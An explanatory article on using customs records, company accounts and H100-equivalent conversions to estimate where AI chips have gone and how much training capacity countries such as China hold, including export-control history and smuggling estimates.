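# Tracking AI chip shipments as evidence of training capacity

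## AI chips, their route to a data centre, and the units used to count them

Tracking AI chip shipments means using trade and business records to work out where AI chips have gone and, from that, how much AI training a country or company could carry out. Governments do this mainly to enforce export controls, which in the US require a licence before certain chips go to certain countries or users. Researchers do it because computing power is one of the main inputs to AI, and the companies that sell the chips do not consistently publish how many they have sold. Both groups use customs statistics, freight documents and company accounts. Most of the evidence concerns US-designed chips and China, because the controls have made that flow the most closely studied.

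### Chips, servers and clusters

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once, which is most of the work of training and running an AI model. Nvidia's H100, the usual point of reference, belongs to the company's Hopper generation, and the later B200 belongs to the next one, Blackwell. People in the industry often call Nvidia's chips GPUs, after the graphics processors they developed from. Google, Amazon and Huawei also design their own chips, called TPU, Trainium and Ascend respectively. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, total shipments from the five biggest designers had reached about 20 million chips by the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia made around half of these chips, but they accounted for more than 66% of the computing capacity, so its share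 depends on whether one counts chips or capacity.

Buyers usually install these chips in groups. An AI server is a computer that holds several of them, along with ordinary processors, memory, network cards and power supplies. H100 servers usually hold eight. Most Blackwell chips go into a larger unit, a rack of 72 that works almost as one machine.

Training produces a model from data, and inference runs the finished model to answer requests. The same chips can do either, so time a chip spends on inference is unavailable for training. The unit of work for both is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. Speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, and a chip's peak speed is the highest rate on its specification sheet. The H100's peak speed is just under 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 8-bit numbers.

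A rough calculation shows why one chip, or one server, is not enough to train a large model. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, a round figure for illustration, would take a single H100 at its peak speed 10²⁶ ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) seconds, or about 1,600 years. Twenty thousand H100s would take about 29 days. The real time would be longer, because chips reach only part of their peak speed (their utilisation) on real work.

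The twenty thousand chips also have to be connected. During training, they all adjust one shared set of numbers, the model's parameters. Each chip works on its own slice of the data or of the model, and the chips must exchange results before the next step can begin, so a slow connection leaves them idle. Networking equipment therefore makes up about 15 to 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Inference depends less on fast connections, since separate servers can answer separate requests. A thousand servers scattered among a hundred offices could run many copies of a model, but would be poorly suited to training a large one.

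### From the design file to the data centre

Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The designer then sends the factory files that describe the chip's physical layout in detail, so there are no goods for customs to count at this stage. TSMC, whose plants are mostly in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading AI chips. It builds the circuits on thin silicon discs called wafers, typically 300 mm across, each of which yields many separate pieces called dies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the fast memory that the chips need and ship it to TSMC, which joins memory and die in one package. Huawei's chips now come through a separate supply chain.

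The records at this stage are private, but analysts estimate how TSMC divides its packaging capacity among customers and infer chip numbers from that. These estimates can be far off. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), which describes how Epoch AI estimates chip sales, cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of this kind that put Amazon's 2025 production of Trainium2 chips at 1.1 to 1.4 million. Epoch AI's later estimate, based largely on the size of two data-centre campuses, is about 2 million.

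The finished chip then goes to a buyer, who is often not the eventual user. Nvidia's report for the quarter to April 2026 (Nvidia, 2026) lists its direct customers as board makers, distributors, contract manufacturers, server brands, cloud companies, AI model makers and system integrators. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro put the chips into servers and sell them on. A 2023 estimate cited by You and colleagues attributes only 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to servers that Nvidia packages itself.

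Most global totals are based on chip sellers' accounts, which record their sales. Nvidia publishes quarterly revenue for the "compute" part of its data-centre business, which came to $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. To turn revenue into chips, You and colleagues split each quarter's figure among chip models, using the company's remarks to investors, and divide each part by an estimated price. The estimated price is the weakest part of this method. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. In the researchers' split, Hopper accounts for about $126 billion, which corresponds to 5 million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000.

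Their model gives 4.3 million, which is close to Huang's figure, but the agreement is not quite an independent check. When the researchers corrected a programming error in January 2026, their count rose above Nvidia's disclosed total. They raised their price assumptions in response, which left the result almost unchanged. The Blackwell figures are harder to compare because Huang counted dies, and each Blackwell package contains two. His slide gave 6 million Blackwell GPUs, which is 3 million by the usual count of packages. The model gives 2.54 million, about 15% fewer.

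Company accounts are a less reliable guide to where chips go than to how many are sold. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reports that during fiscal 2026 Nvidia switched from assigning revenue by shipping destination to assigning it by the country of the direct customer's headquarters. On that basis, the United States accounted for $149.6 billion of the year's revenue. Nvidia's annual filing, *Segment Information* (2026), states that the locations of the end customer and the shipment may differ from the headquarters location. If an American cloud company buys chips for a data centre in Malaysia, Nvidia assigns the revenue to the United States.

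Analysts trace where chips go through the documents that accompany shipments. The exporter files an export declaration with customs in the exporting country, giving the goods' value, quantity or weight, destination and HS code (the international customs number for a class of goods). The carrier issues a freight bill naming the sender and receiver, and the importer files an import entry when the goods arrive. According to AI Analytics' *CBP US Trade Statistics*, each shipment that clears US customs generates a transaction record, and the customs agency and the Census Bureau compile these records into monthly figures by commodity, country and port. The public usually sees only the monthly figures, which don't identify individual consignments.

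A chip may cross several borders, first as a package on its way to a server factory and then inside a server, and each crossing generates new paperwork. Adding up the crossings counts the chip more than once, while looking only under "chips" can miss it because customs records a server as a computer. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) indicates the scale of the problem for semiconductors of all kinds. The United States uses perhaps a quarter of the world's chips and makes about 10%, so its net imports should be around 15% of world production. Its official chip imports in 2023 were $40 billion, or 3% of the world total.

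Customs data can still yield an estimate of where the computing power went if it is used carefully. In October 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate that combines customs records with domestic production figures. As Epoch AI's *AI chips* summarises it, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes.

At the end of the route, the server is installed in a rack and the operator records it in an installation log or inventory, ideally with serial numbers. This record is the closest to actual computing, but outsiders rarely see it, and it can lag well behind the others. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* aims to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, rather than chips already running, since a data centre needs power and cooling before it can switch them on.

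### Converting a mixed batch

AI chips differ so much in speed that a plain count of them is a poor measure of computing power, so they are commonly counted in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI calculates this figure by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of the H100, then multiplying the ratio by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each with a rated speed about 2.3 times that of an H100, equal about 2.3 million H100e.

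The example here is an imaginary consignment of 1,000 servers with eight chips each, in four models. The A100 is the H100's predecessor, and the H20 is a slowed-down Hopper chip that Nvidia designed for China. In one record, You and colleagues convert 147,645 A100s into 46,554 H100e, or about 0.32 H100e each. The ratios for the B200 and H20 come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of chip smuggling. It values a batch of 50,000 chips, 80% of them B200s, at about 111,000 H100e, so each B200 is worth about 2.5 H100e if the rest are Hopper chips. It also equates almost $18 billion worth of H20s with around 220,000 H100e. At some $12,000 apiece, that is 1.5 million chips, worth about 0.15 H100e each.

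| Chip | H100e per chip | Chips in the batch | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.315 | 3,200 | 1,008 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 1,600 | 240 |
| H100 | 1 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| B200 | 2.5 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Total | | 8,000 | about 5,650 |

The B200s are a tenth of the chips but more than a third of the capacity. If all 8,000 chips had been H20s, the total would be 1,200 H100e, and if all had been B200s, it would be 20,000. A document that gives the number of chips but not the model therefore leaves their capacity uncertain by a factor of about 17. Assumptions about the model also affect real estimates. When Epoch AI revised its assumptions about which TPU models Google had been buying and about the profit margins of Google's supplier, the estimated number of TPUs rose by about 5% and their estimated combined capacity by 36%.

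H100e is based on chip specifications, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy for real performance. For example, the H200 is an H100 with 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. The extra memory helps a good deal with large models, but the H200 still counts as one H100e. The specifications of some chips are also uncertain. Published speeds for Huawei's Ascend 910B put it anywhere from 0.28 to 0.40 H100e.

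US regulations use a related unit, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates 12 million TPP with about 750 H100s, or about 16,000 TPP each. Chips usually run twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so TPP and H100e mostly rank chips similarly.

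### The dates of the US controls

Whether a chip shipment to China was lawful depends on the month it was made. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls, began controlling exports of advanced AI chips. Nvidia sold China reduced versions, the A800 and H800, until Commerce barred those too in October 2023. Nvidia followed with the H20 in February 2024. Commerce required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and reversed this in July 2025, but Epoch AI notes that China then restricted H20 imports itself. In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to allow sales of the much faster H200, which Stratechery's *AI Chips* described as effectively unwinding the earlier controls. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, applicants must show that the exports will not reduce the capacity available to US customers.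 In November 2026 BIS (2026) announced a rule that extends the controls to the use of chips over a network from other countries.

### From a record to a capability

Before using a customs record to support a claim about a country's AI, an analyst has to connect it to a chip, a location, a user, a training run and a capability, in that order. The record has to refer to AI chips of a known model, not other computing equipment. The chips have to be at the location listed in the paperwork, not in a warehouse or a third country. Somebody has to be using them, and the user may not be the owner. Epoch AI points out that most developers of the leading models do not own the chips they use. The user has to connect enough of the chips and commit them to a training run for long enough, even though research and inference compete for the same machines. The run then has to produce a capable model, which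 depends on data and skill as well as hardware.

An error at any link carries forward. If an analyst mistakes the 8,000 chips in the table for H100s, the estimate starts at 8,000 H100e instead of 5,650. That is 42% too high, and so is the estimate of the largest training run that the batch could support. If a quarter of the servers, in the same mix, then leave the country unnoticed, the overstatement grows to nearly 90%. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, but an analyst can't tell from the final figure whether they have.

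## Four views of what hardware records can prove

Researchers, officials and chip companies disagree about how much of that chain hardware records can support. Some analysts think a count of a country's chips is accurate enough to guide policy, provided its error range is reported honestly. Nvidia maintained until late 2026 that there was no evidence of diversion, which means moving controlled chips to a destination or user that the export rules forbid. Others accept that diversion happens but think sales records end too early to measure it, so someone has to check the chips after the sale. Some critics doubt that even a perfect count would reveal much about the AI models a country can build. Many of those involved hold more than one of these views.

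### A rough count is still useful

The main defenders of counting chips are Epoch AI, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Zakaria adds up the chips China bought legally, the chips it made, the chips smuggled in and the chips Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. He is most confident about the legal purchases, which he puts at 395,000 to 570,000 H100 equivalents, because the sellers are public companies whose filings show much of their business with China.

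His total is about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. His colleague Nick Corvino instead estimated how much computing China's AI models need for training and use, and reached nearly the same figure. They compared results only after both had finished. Their agreement is encouraging, but estimates this uncertain can also agree by luck.

Zakaria calls the answer "unknowable for any tight ranges" and is confident of his figure only to within an order of magnitude, which is much looser than his own 90% range. He compares his total with a world stock of 20 million H100e. If his range is right, Chinese companies have between 9% and 24% of the world's AI computing power, which is precise enough to show that they have less than half.

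Counting chips is much less useful for estimating smuggling. Epoch AI's 90% range for chips smuggled through 2025 is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. Smuggling could therefore be anything from a secondary source of China's AI computing power to the source of most of it, and a government would want to know which before deciding how much to spend on enforcement.

In CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist argue that the case for large-scale smuggling doesn't depend on any single source. They cite China's long history of smuggling American technology, the superiority of US chips over those that Chinese developers could buy legally, reports by six news outlets, and open listings of controlled chips on Chinese online marketplaces. The history and the incentive are reasons to expect smuggling, but both would exist even if nobody had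 smuggled a chip, so the evidence that it happened has to come mainly from the reports and listings. They describe their estimate for 2024, which has a median of 140,000 chips, as a "high-level distribution of possible outcomes, rather than a summation of confirmed smuggling ...".

The main reason to publish a figure is that governments will act on some belief about the number anyway. Zakaria writes that without a credible figure, judgements about export controls can only be "based on hunches".

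### Allegations are not proof

Nvidia was the leading sceptic of claims that its chips were being diverted. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that the company's systems weighed "nearly two tons" and were easy to track, Quartz reported. Nvidia also told reporters that year that building a data centre from smuggled products made no technical or economic sense, because the company serviced only authorised products.

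The weight argument applies to the largest systems. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, and Grunewald and Fist cite news reports in which Chinese dealers described relabelling shipments as tea or toys. The servicing argument is better, but it concerns how well smuggled chips work, not how many there are.

Nvidia had a stronger case when it asked for proof. An indictment sets out what prosecutors hope to show, and a dealer who talks to a reporter or advertises online may exaggerate his stock. A server missing from a data centre in Malaysia may be in China or in a nearby warehouse. Epoch AI concedes that the allegations in its database are "largely not yet proven in a court of law", and its estimate also depends on an assumption about how much smuggling goes undetected.

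Nvidia, by contrast, could inspect the chips in person. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) reports that Huang told Bloomberg in October 2026 that Nvidia had counted every GPU deployed at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company under investigation in the US over possible smuggling. A physical count is better evidence than a customs record, but only for the chips inspectors get to see. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang later told senators that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some inspections of its shipments were blocked.

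US officials did not share Nvidia's doubts. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told lawmakers in 2025 that chip diversion was "a fact." In June 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Nvidia that several Justice Department cases undermined Huang's statements. Her letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) cites one case involving $510 million worth of allegedly diverted servers. The Chinese Foreign Ministry denied a report that a Megaspeed executive had passed information to Beijing, but its denial did not address the movement of chips.

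Nvidia's position began to shift in November 2026 and changed openly in December. On 30 November the company announced stricter checks on customers abroad to help with "the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion", without admitting that any had occurred (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The next day Huang, who had resigned on 12 November and returned later that month, testified under oath to a closed House session. Representative Gregory Meeks said afterwards that Huang now agreed that some chips had gone to China (Deutscher, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China*).

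On 3 December Huang publicly told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He gave up the general claim but kept narrower ones. He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, though it was still investigating. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he added that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. His admission is consistent with a thousand smuggled chips or a million, so it doesn't establish the scale of the smuggling.

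### The records end too early

Huang told the senators that the smuggling happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". Advocates of checks after the sale have long argued something similar. Nvidia's accounts describe its sales to direct customers, so they don't show a later, unlawful sale. The export rules have a similar limit. Officials enforce them mainly when chips are sold and shipped, as Tom's Hardware notes, and rely heavily on declarations of how the buyer will use the chips.

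C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records for restricted Nvidia chips. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. At the average price of about $30,000 per chip in the university and institute purchases, those shipments would amount to fewer than 500 chips, whereas Grunewald and Fist's median for 2024 alone is 140,000.

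The documents support a count of a few hundred chips, but C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume" because it counted only chips that the documents named explicitly. Searching more documents of the same kind would not establish the true volume, since smugglers have good reason to leave out the chips' names. C4ADS therefore wants companies and governments to verify who has the chips after the sale.

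Grunewald and Fist want this too, although they also defend estimates. They propose that companies notify BIS whenever they export or re-export a controlled chip or transfer its ownership, and that chip designers add software that lets owners prove a chip is not in China. The checks would produce data and also deter smugglers, because investigators could trace a chip its owner couldn't account for to the exporter responsible. Zakaria would go further and have cloud companies identify their customers, since the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad is one of the two largest uncertainties in his total.

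Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in 2025 to require location checks on exported chips. Its supporters argue that American companies could then sell to more countries without losing track of their products. The Korea Times reports that the bill has backing from both parties.

Nvidia has adopted part of the remedy. It will require cloud companies outside the US that specialise in AI computing to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products", according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. The tool covered more than 100,000 chips when Nvidia made the announcement, only around 1% of the roughly 10 million AI chips the company had shipped by the end of 2025.

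### Chips are a poor guide to capability

Even a verified location does not reveal what a chip is computing or how good the result will be. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made a general version of this objection in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which criticized regulating AI models by the number of operations used to train them. She argued that the relationship between this number and a model's risks is uncertain and keeps changing, because better data and methods let later, smaller models outperform earlier, larger ones. Her examples are now old, but the objection applies more strongly to chip counts, which are a less direct measure of capability than the compute used in a known training run.

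People who cite efficient Chinese models make the same argument. If a company such as DeepSeek can build a strong model with few chips, or by distillation (training a new model on the answers of an existing one), then a small stock of chips doesn't imply weak models. But the example supports the argument only if we know which chips the company used. Quartz reported in 2025 that US officials were investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips through intermediaries. If it had, its success would be evidence of uncounted chips as much as of efficiency.

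The H100e is an especially poor measure of capacity for inference (answering users' requests), though Zakaria uses it because nobody has a better unit. He points out that the H20, which counts as only about 0.15 H100e, is arguably better than the H100 at inference because of its fast memory. For inference, China's H20s may therefore be worth several times what they add to his total.

Grunewald and Fist looked at 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025 whose training hardware is public. Only two used Chinese chips, which suggests that developers valued American ones highly. This finding does not show how much better a model becomes when its developer has twice as many American chips.

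Much of the argument over US policy depends on that relationship. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes how Anthropic and other supporters of tight controls want the US to use its lead in computing power while AI systems increasingly help build their successors. Huang and others don't expect AI development to reach such a turning point, and argue that tighter controls would push China to make its own chips sooner. Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement would give the US twelve times as much computing power as Chinese firms can use in 2027, compared with seven times under a more permissive policy. Counting chips can help check those ratios, but how much better a twelvefold lead is than a sevenfold one depends on what the extra chips can achieve.

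### Where the views part

These positions overlap a good deal. Epoch AI acknowledges that most of the allegations are unproven, and Nvidia now accepts that some smuggling takes place. Grunewald and Fist publish estimates while asking for checks that would replace much of the guesswork. Nvidia's old claim that smuggled chips make poor data centres is about capability, so someone who believed it could still accept Epoch AI's count. Someone could also doubt that chip counts predict anything about models and still want governments to track chips, since enforcing an export rule doesn't require a forecast.

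The remaining disagreements are largely about facts, and better evidence could settle them:

- **Can trade records tell AI chips from other goods?** Analysts who trace shipments need to pick out AI servers from other computers. Comparing a sample of customs entries with the invoices for the same goods would show how often they succeed.
- **When chips are missing from a buyer's data centre, are they in China?** They may be in storage, or the buyer may have resold them lawfully. A full inventory by serial number, including unopened boxes, would answer this for a single buyer.
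- **What share of smuggling comes to light?** Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. If inspectors traced a random sample of exported chips, they could estimate the total without relying on the cases that happened to surface.
- **How many chips does China make?** In Rhodium's strict-enforcement scenario, the US lead in 2030 is either seventeen times or five times, depending on Chinese production. Factory output and the number of working chips per wafer would narrow that range.
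- **How much computing power do Chinese companies rent abroad?** Cloud companies' customer records could show this, if the companies know who their customers' owners are.
- **Do smuggled chips work well together?** Nvidia has said that they don't. Operating logs from a large cluster of them, or a leading model that a developer had demonstrably trained on one, would test the claim.
- **How closely does a stock of chips predict a developer's largest training run, and the quality of the model?** Developers whose hardware and results are both public offer a comparison, though they may not be typical.
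- **Would location checks catch diverted chips?** A trial could move some chips without telling the people running the checks, and let others try to fake their location.

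## Can trade records tell AI chips from other goods?

Before using a trade record as evidence of training capacity, an analyst must show that it refers to AI chips. Customs data alone rarely show this, because no international code covers only AI chips. The analyst has to choose the codes most likely to include them, estimate how much of the trade under those codes is in other goods, and assume a price to convert dollars into computing power. The analyst can partly check the results against the chip sellers' financial accounts.

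### Which codes contain AI chips

Customs classifies goods mainly by what they physically are, and an HS code becomes more specific as it gets longer. The first four digits give a heading, such as 8471 for computers, and the first six give a subheading, such as 8471.30 for laptops. Countries then add their own digits. The US has a ten-digit code, 8542310040, for graphics processors. Most international trade data stop at six digits.

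An AI chip can fall under at least four of these six-digit codes, depending largely on how much equipment surrounds it when it crosses the border.

| Code | What it covers | AI goods under it | Ordinary goods under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processor and controller chips | AI chips shipped on their own | Processors for phones, cars and appliances |
| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | AI accelerator cards | Gaming graphics cards and other computer parts |
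| 8471.50 | Processing units | Complete AI servers, such as Nvidia's DGX | Ordinary servers |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | Nvidia's HGX baseboards, which carry a server's AI chips | Add-on units for ordinary computers |

The obvious code to search, 8542.31, is a poor proxy for AI chips. OEC BotMarket's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), which uses it this way, puts world imports under the code at $304 billion in 2023. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing products over almost the same twelve months was $38.9 billion, about an eighth as much. The leading importers were Hong Kong, China, Singapore and South Korea, which matches the pattern of the electronics trade much better than the location of AI data centres.

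A more detailed code does not necessarily help. In *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, four economists at the US Federal Reserve (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026) found that US imports under the ten-digit American code were far below what TSMC's production for Nvidia would imply. They think this is probably because most of the processors enter the country inside graphics cards and servers, which have other codes.

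Countries also classify the same goods differently. In July 2025 the US and Taiwan each reported roughly $13 billion of trade with the other under 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30 combined. The US put most of it under 8471.50, while Taiwan reported more under each of the other two codes. A search of 8471.50 alone would therefore have given very different totals depending on which country's records were used. Analysts and manufacturers can also choose different codes. OEC BotMarket measures server trade using 8471.80, but according to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia classifies its own servers under 8471.50.

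De Soyres and colleagues therefore add the three codes together and leave out 8542.31. Their definition is much narrower than the World Trade Organization's, which covers about 100 product lines, starting with raw silicon. Adding the codes largely removes the disagreement between US and Taiwanese records, but the total still includes ordinary goods. The economists' example of a product under 8473.30 is Nvidia's GeForce RTX, a line of graphics cards sold largely to gamers. Epoch AI excludes gaming cards from its count of AI chips.

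### Taking out the other goods

Ordinary goods make up a large part of the total. World trade under the three codes came to more than $272 billion in the first half of 2025, or about $45 billion a month. World imports were already about $24 billion in January 2022 and $20 billion in February, months before Nvidia shipped its first H100 (Federal Reserve 2026, data tables for the note's charts). Nvidia's revenue from AI computing products averaged less than $1 billion a month in the year that began that February. Even if every chip crossed several borders and other companies' chips were included, most of the goods under these codes in early 2022 can't have been AI hardware.

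A crude correction treats early 2022 as the normal level of trade and attributes all later growth to AI. This gives about $23 billion a month for the first half of 2025, whereas Nvidia's computing revenue averaged only about $12 billion a month between February and October of that year. Other companies' AI chips and the ordinary components in finished AI servers explain some of the difference. But ordinary computer trade may also have grown, and importers made some purchases earlier than planned in early 2025. The correction therefore gives at best an upper estimate for AI goods, and only if ordinary trade did not shrink.

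Where customs publishes quantities as well as values, an analyst can make a better estimate using the average price. Suppose a country imports 1,000 units under customs code 8471.50 for $50 million, and an eight-chip AI server costs $270,000. If the ordinary servers in the batch cost $5,000 each, about 170 of the units must be AI servers, and they account for 92% of the value. If the ordinary servers cost $20,000 each, only 120 units are AI servers, and they account for 65% of the value. The method works best when ordinary goods are cheap and the monthly figure covers few shipments.

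Goods that cross more than one border are also hard to count in dollars. Mexico imports much of its AI-related hardware from Taiwan, assembles equipment and sells most of it to the US. Suppose a Mexican factory buys the boards for 1,000 AI servers at $195,000 each and exports the finished servers to the US at $270,000 each. Adding both countries' imports gives $465 million but counts the same 8,000 chips twice. Subtracting Mexico's exports from its imports gives minus $75 million, even though 8,000 chips entered the country and 8,000 left. The analyst therefore has to convert dollars into chips before subtracting re-exports.

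Nearly all leading AI chips are first shipped from Taiwan, which international databases may not list by name. World Trade Atlas, a site that maps trade flows, includes Taiwan under "Other Asia, nes" (not elsewhere specified). An analyst tracking the chips therefore usually needs Taiwan's own statistics.

### From dollars to computing power

Even an analyst who knew that a $1 billion shipment consisted entirely of H100s could not tell how many chips it contained without knowing whether they were shipped on boards or in complete servers. Epoch AI cites estimates from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, that in 2023 a board with eight H100s cost about $195,000 and the complete server about $270,000. At those prices, $1 billion would buy about 41,000 chips on boards, nearly 40% more than the roughly 29,600 it would buy in complete servers.

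The chip model matters more. The next table converts $1 billion into a number of chips, using Epoch AI's price range for each model. These ranges are meant to reflect Nvidia's revenue per chip. The H100 range is for 2025 and the H20 range is for 2024.

| Chip | Price per chip | H100e per chip | H100e for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | $10,000–15,000 | 0.15 | 10,000–15,000 |
| A100 | $10,000–15,000 | 0.315 | 21,000–31,500 |
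| H100 | $22,000–30,000 | 1 | 33,300–45,500 |
| B200 (in GB200 systems) | $33,000–42,000 | 2.5 | 59,500–75,800 |

The same $1 billion can buy anything from 10,000 to about 76,000 H100e. Newer chips cost more each but much less per unit of computing power, so steady spending buys more computing power as buyers move to newer generations. The H20, by contrast, cost Chinese buyers about $80,000 per H100e at a typical price of $12,000 a chip, roughly three times what an H100 cost. The H20's strength at inference, which ChinaTalk points out, may explain part of the premium.

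Customs values also add some error. The table's prices leave out much of the ordinary equipment in a server, while estimates collected by Epoch AI for complete GB200 racks range from $36,000 to $49,000 per chip. Dividing a rack's declared value by the price of a chip would therefore usually overestimate the number of chips.

### Epoch AI's estimate by country

Epoch AI estimates in its AI Chip Imports explorer that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, which leaves about 18% for the rest of the world. The explorer needs production data as well as customs records because a chip that Huawei makes and sells within China never crosses a border as a finished product. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz introduced the explorer in October 2026, and its database was last updated in November.

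Some of the errors described above distort countries' shares less than they distort totals. Assuming prices 20% too low for every country raises the estimated total by a quarter but leaves the shares unchanged. Errors that affect some countries more than others do change the shares. China's share is the most exposed, because for more than a year its legal purchases from Nvidia were mostly H20s. An analyst who priced and rated those chips as H100s would overestimate the computing power China received from them by a factor of about three.

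Smuggling could also lower China's apparent share. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips smuggled into China through 2025 make up roughly 3% of the world's stock. Its 90% range is 1.5% to 8% of the 20 million H100e that ChinaTalk uses for that stock. If customs records placed all of these chips in other countries, China's true share would be about 13% at the median and perhaps 18% at the top of the range. The actual error is probably smaller, since Chinese customs seems to record some smuggled servers as imports.

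Counting data centres provides a check that does not depend on customs codes. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* maps 482 computing clusters from another Epoch AI database and finds 77.6% of their capacity in the US and 10.8% in China. These shares are close to the explorer's result, but gaps in the data weaken the support they give it. According to de Soyres and colleagues, the cluster database covers only 10 to 20% of the world's total capacity, and its Chinese figures are a lower bound because information about China's data centres is scarce. Smuggled chips are likely to be missing from both the explorer and the cluster database.

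ChinaTalk's estimate for China, 2.8 million H100e, is about 14% of its world total. The two figures do not conflict, because ChinaTalk also counts chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a machine's location doesn't necessarily determine who uses it.

### Taiwan's exports to Malaysia

Customs codes can reveal a surge in trade on a single route, as they did for Taiwan's exports to Malaysia in early 2025. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion worth of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up 366% from $402 million a year earlier, according to APH Networks' *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. The figure for March 2023 was $3.4 million.

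Lennart Heim, who researches AI and computing power, pointed out the increase that April. He wrote that the figures, from the 8471.8 group of codes, showed "patterns consistent with AI chips". He suggested that buyers might be hurrying to beat US export rules due to take effect on 15 May, or that Malaysian companies might be processing the goods before shipping them elsewhere. Ordinary computer equipment shares the HS codes that AI hardware uses, but laptops have their own six-digit code, so Tom's Hardware was too pessimistic when it cautioned that HS codes alone can't distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops.

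Even so, the evidence that much of the shipment was AI hardware is fairly strong. Two years earlier the route had carried almost nothing under this classification, so it had little of the ordinary trade that dominates the world totals. Taiwan is also one of the countries that report a lot of AI equipment under 8471.80. The shipment's value was about 15% of Nvidia's average monthly computing revenue that year, which is large for one country but not impossible. The main alternative is that a manufacturer had started assembling ordinary computers in Malaysia from Taiwanese parts. Invoices for a few of the shipments would show which explanation is right.

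The code did not show how much computing power the goods contained. If they were all H100 boards at $195,000 each, Malaysia received about 77,000 H100e in March. If they were all Blackwell chips at the prices in the table, it received about 112,000 to 142,000 H100e. If half the value was ordinary equipment, these figures would halve.

The surge also did not show that anyone had broken the law. The rules that Heim mentioned would have required a licence for exports of advanced chips worldwide, but the Trump administration announced days before the deadline that it would not enforce them, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. The US did not add a licence requirement for Malaysia until November 2026. A Malaysian data centre that bought advanced chips for its own use in March 2025 would ordinarily have been within the rules.

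In March 2025, Fortune reported that the US had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. Zafrul Aziz, the Malaysian trade minister, said the Americans wanted to make sure that servers reached their intended data centres and did not "suddenly move to another ship". An official who inspects a shipment can read the model number and the buyer's name, which published trade statistics don't include. Those statistics do contain one clue to where servers went after reaching Malaysia. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

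### Sales as an upper limit

Unlike trade records, company accounts show little about where chips went, but Nvidia's do separate its computing products for data centres from its gaming cards. Nvidia's revenue from these data-centre products was $11.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2023, $38.9 billion in the year to January 2024, $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025, and $111 billion in the nine months to October 2025.

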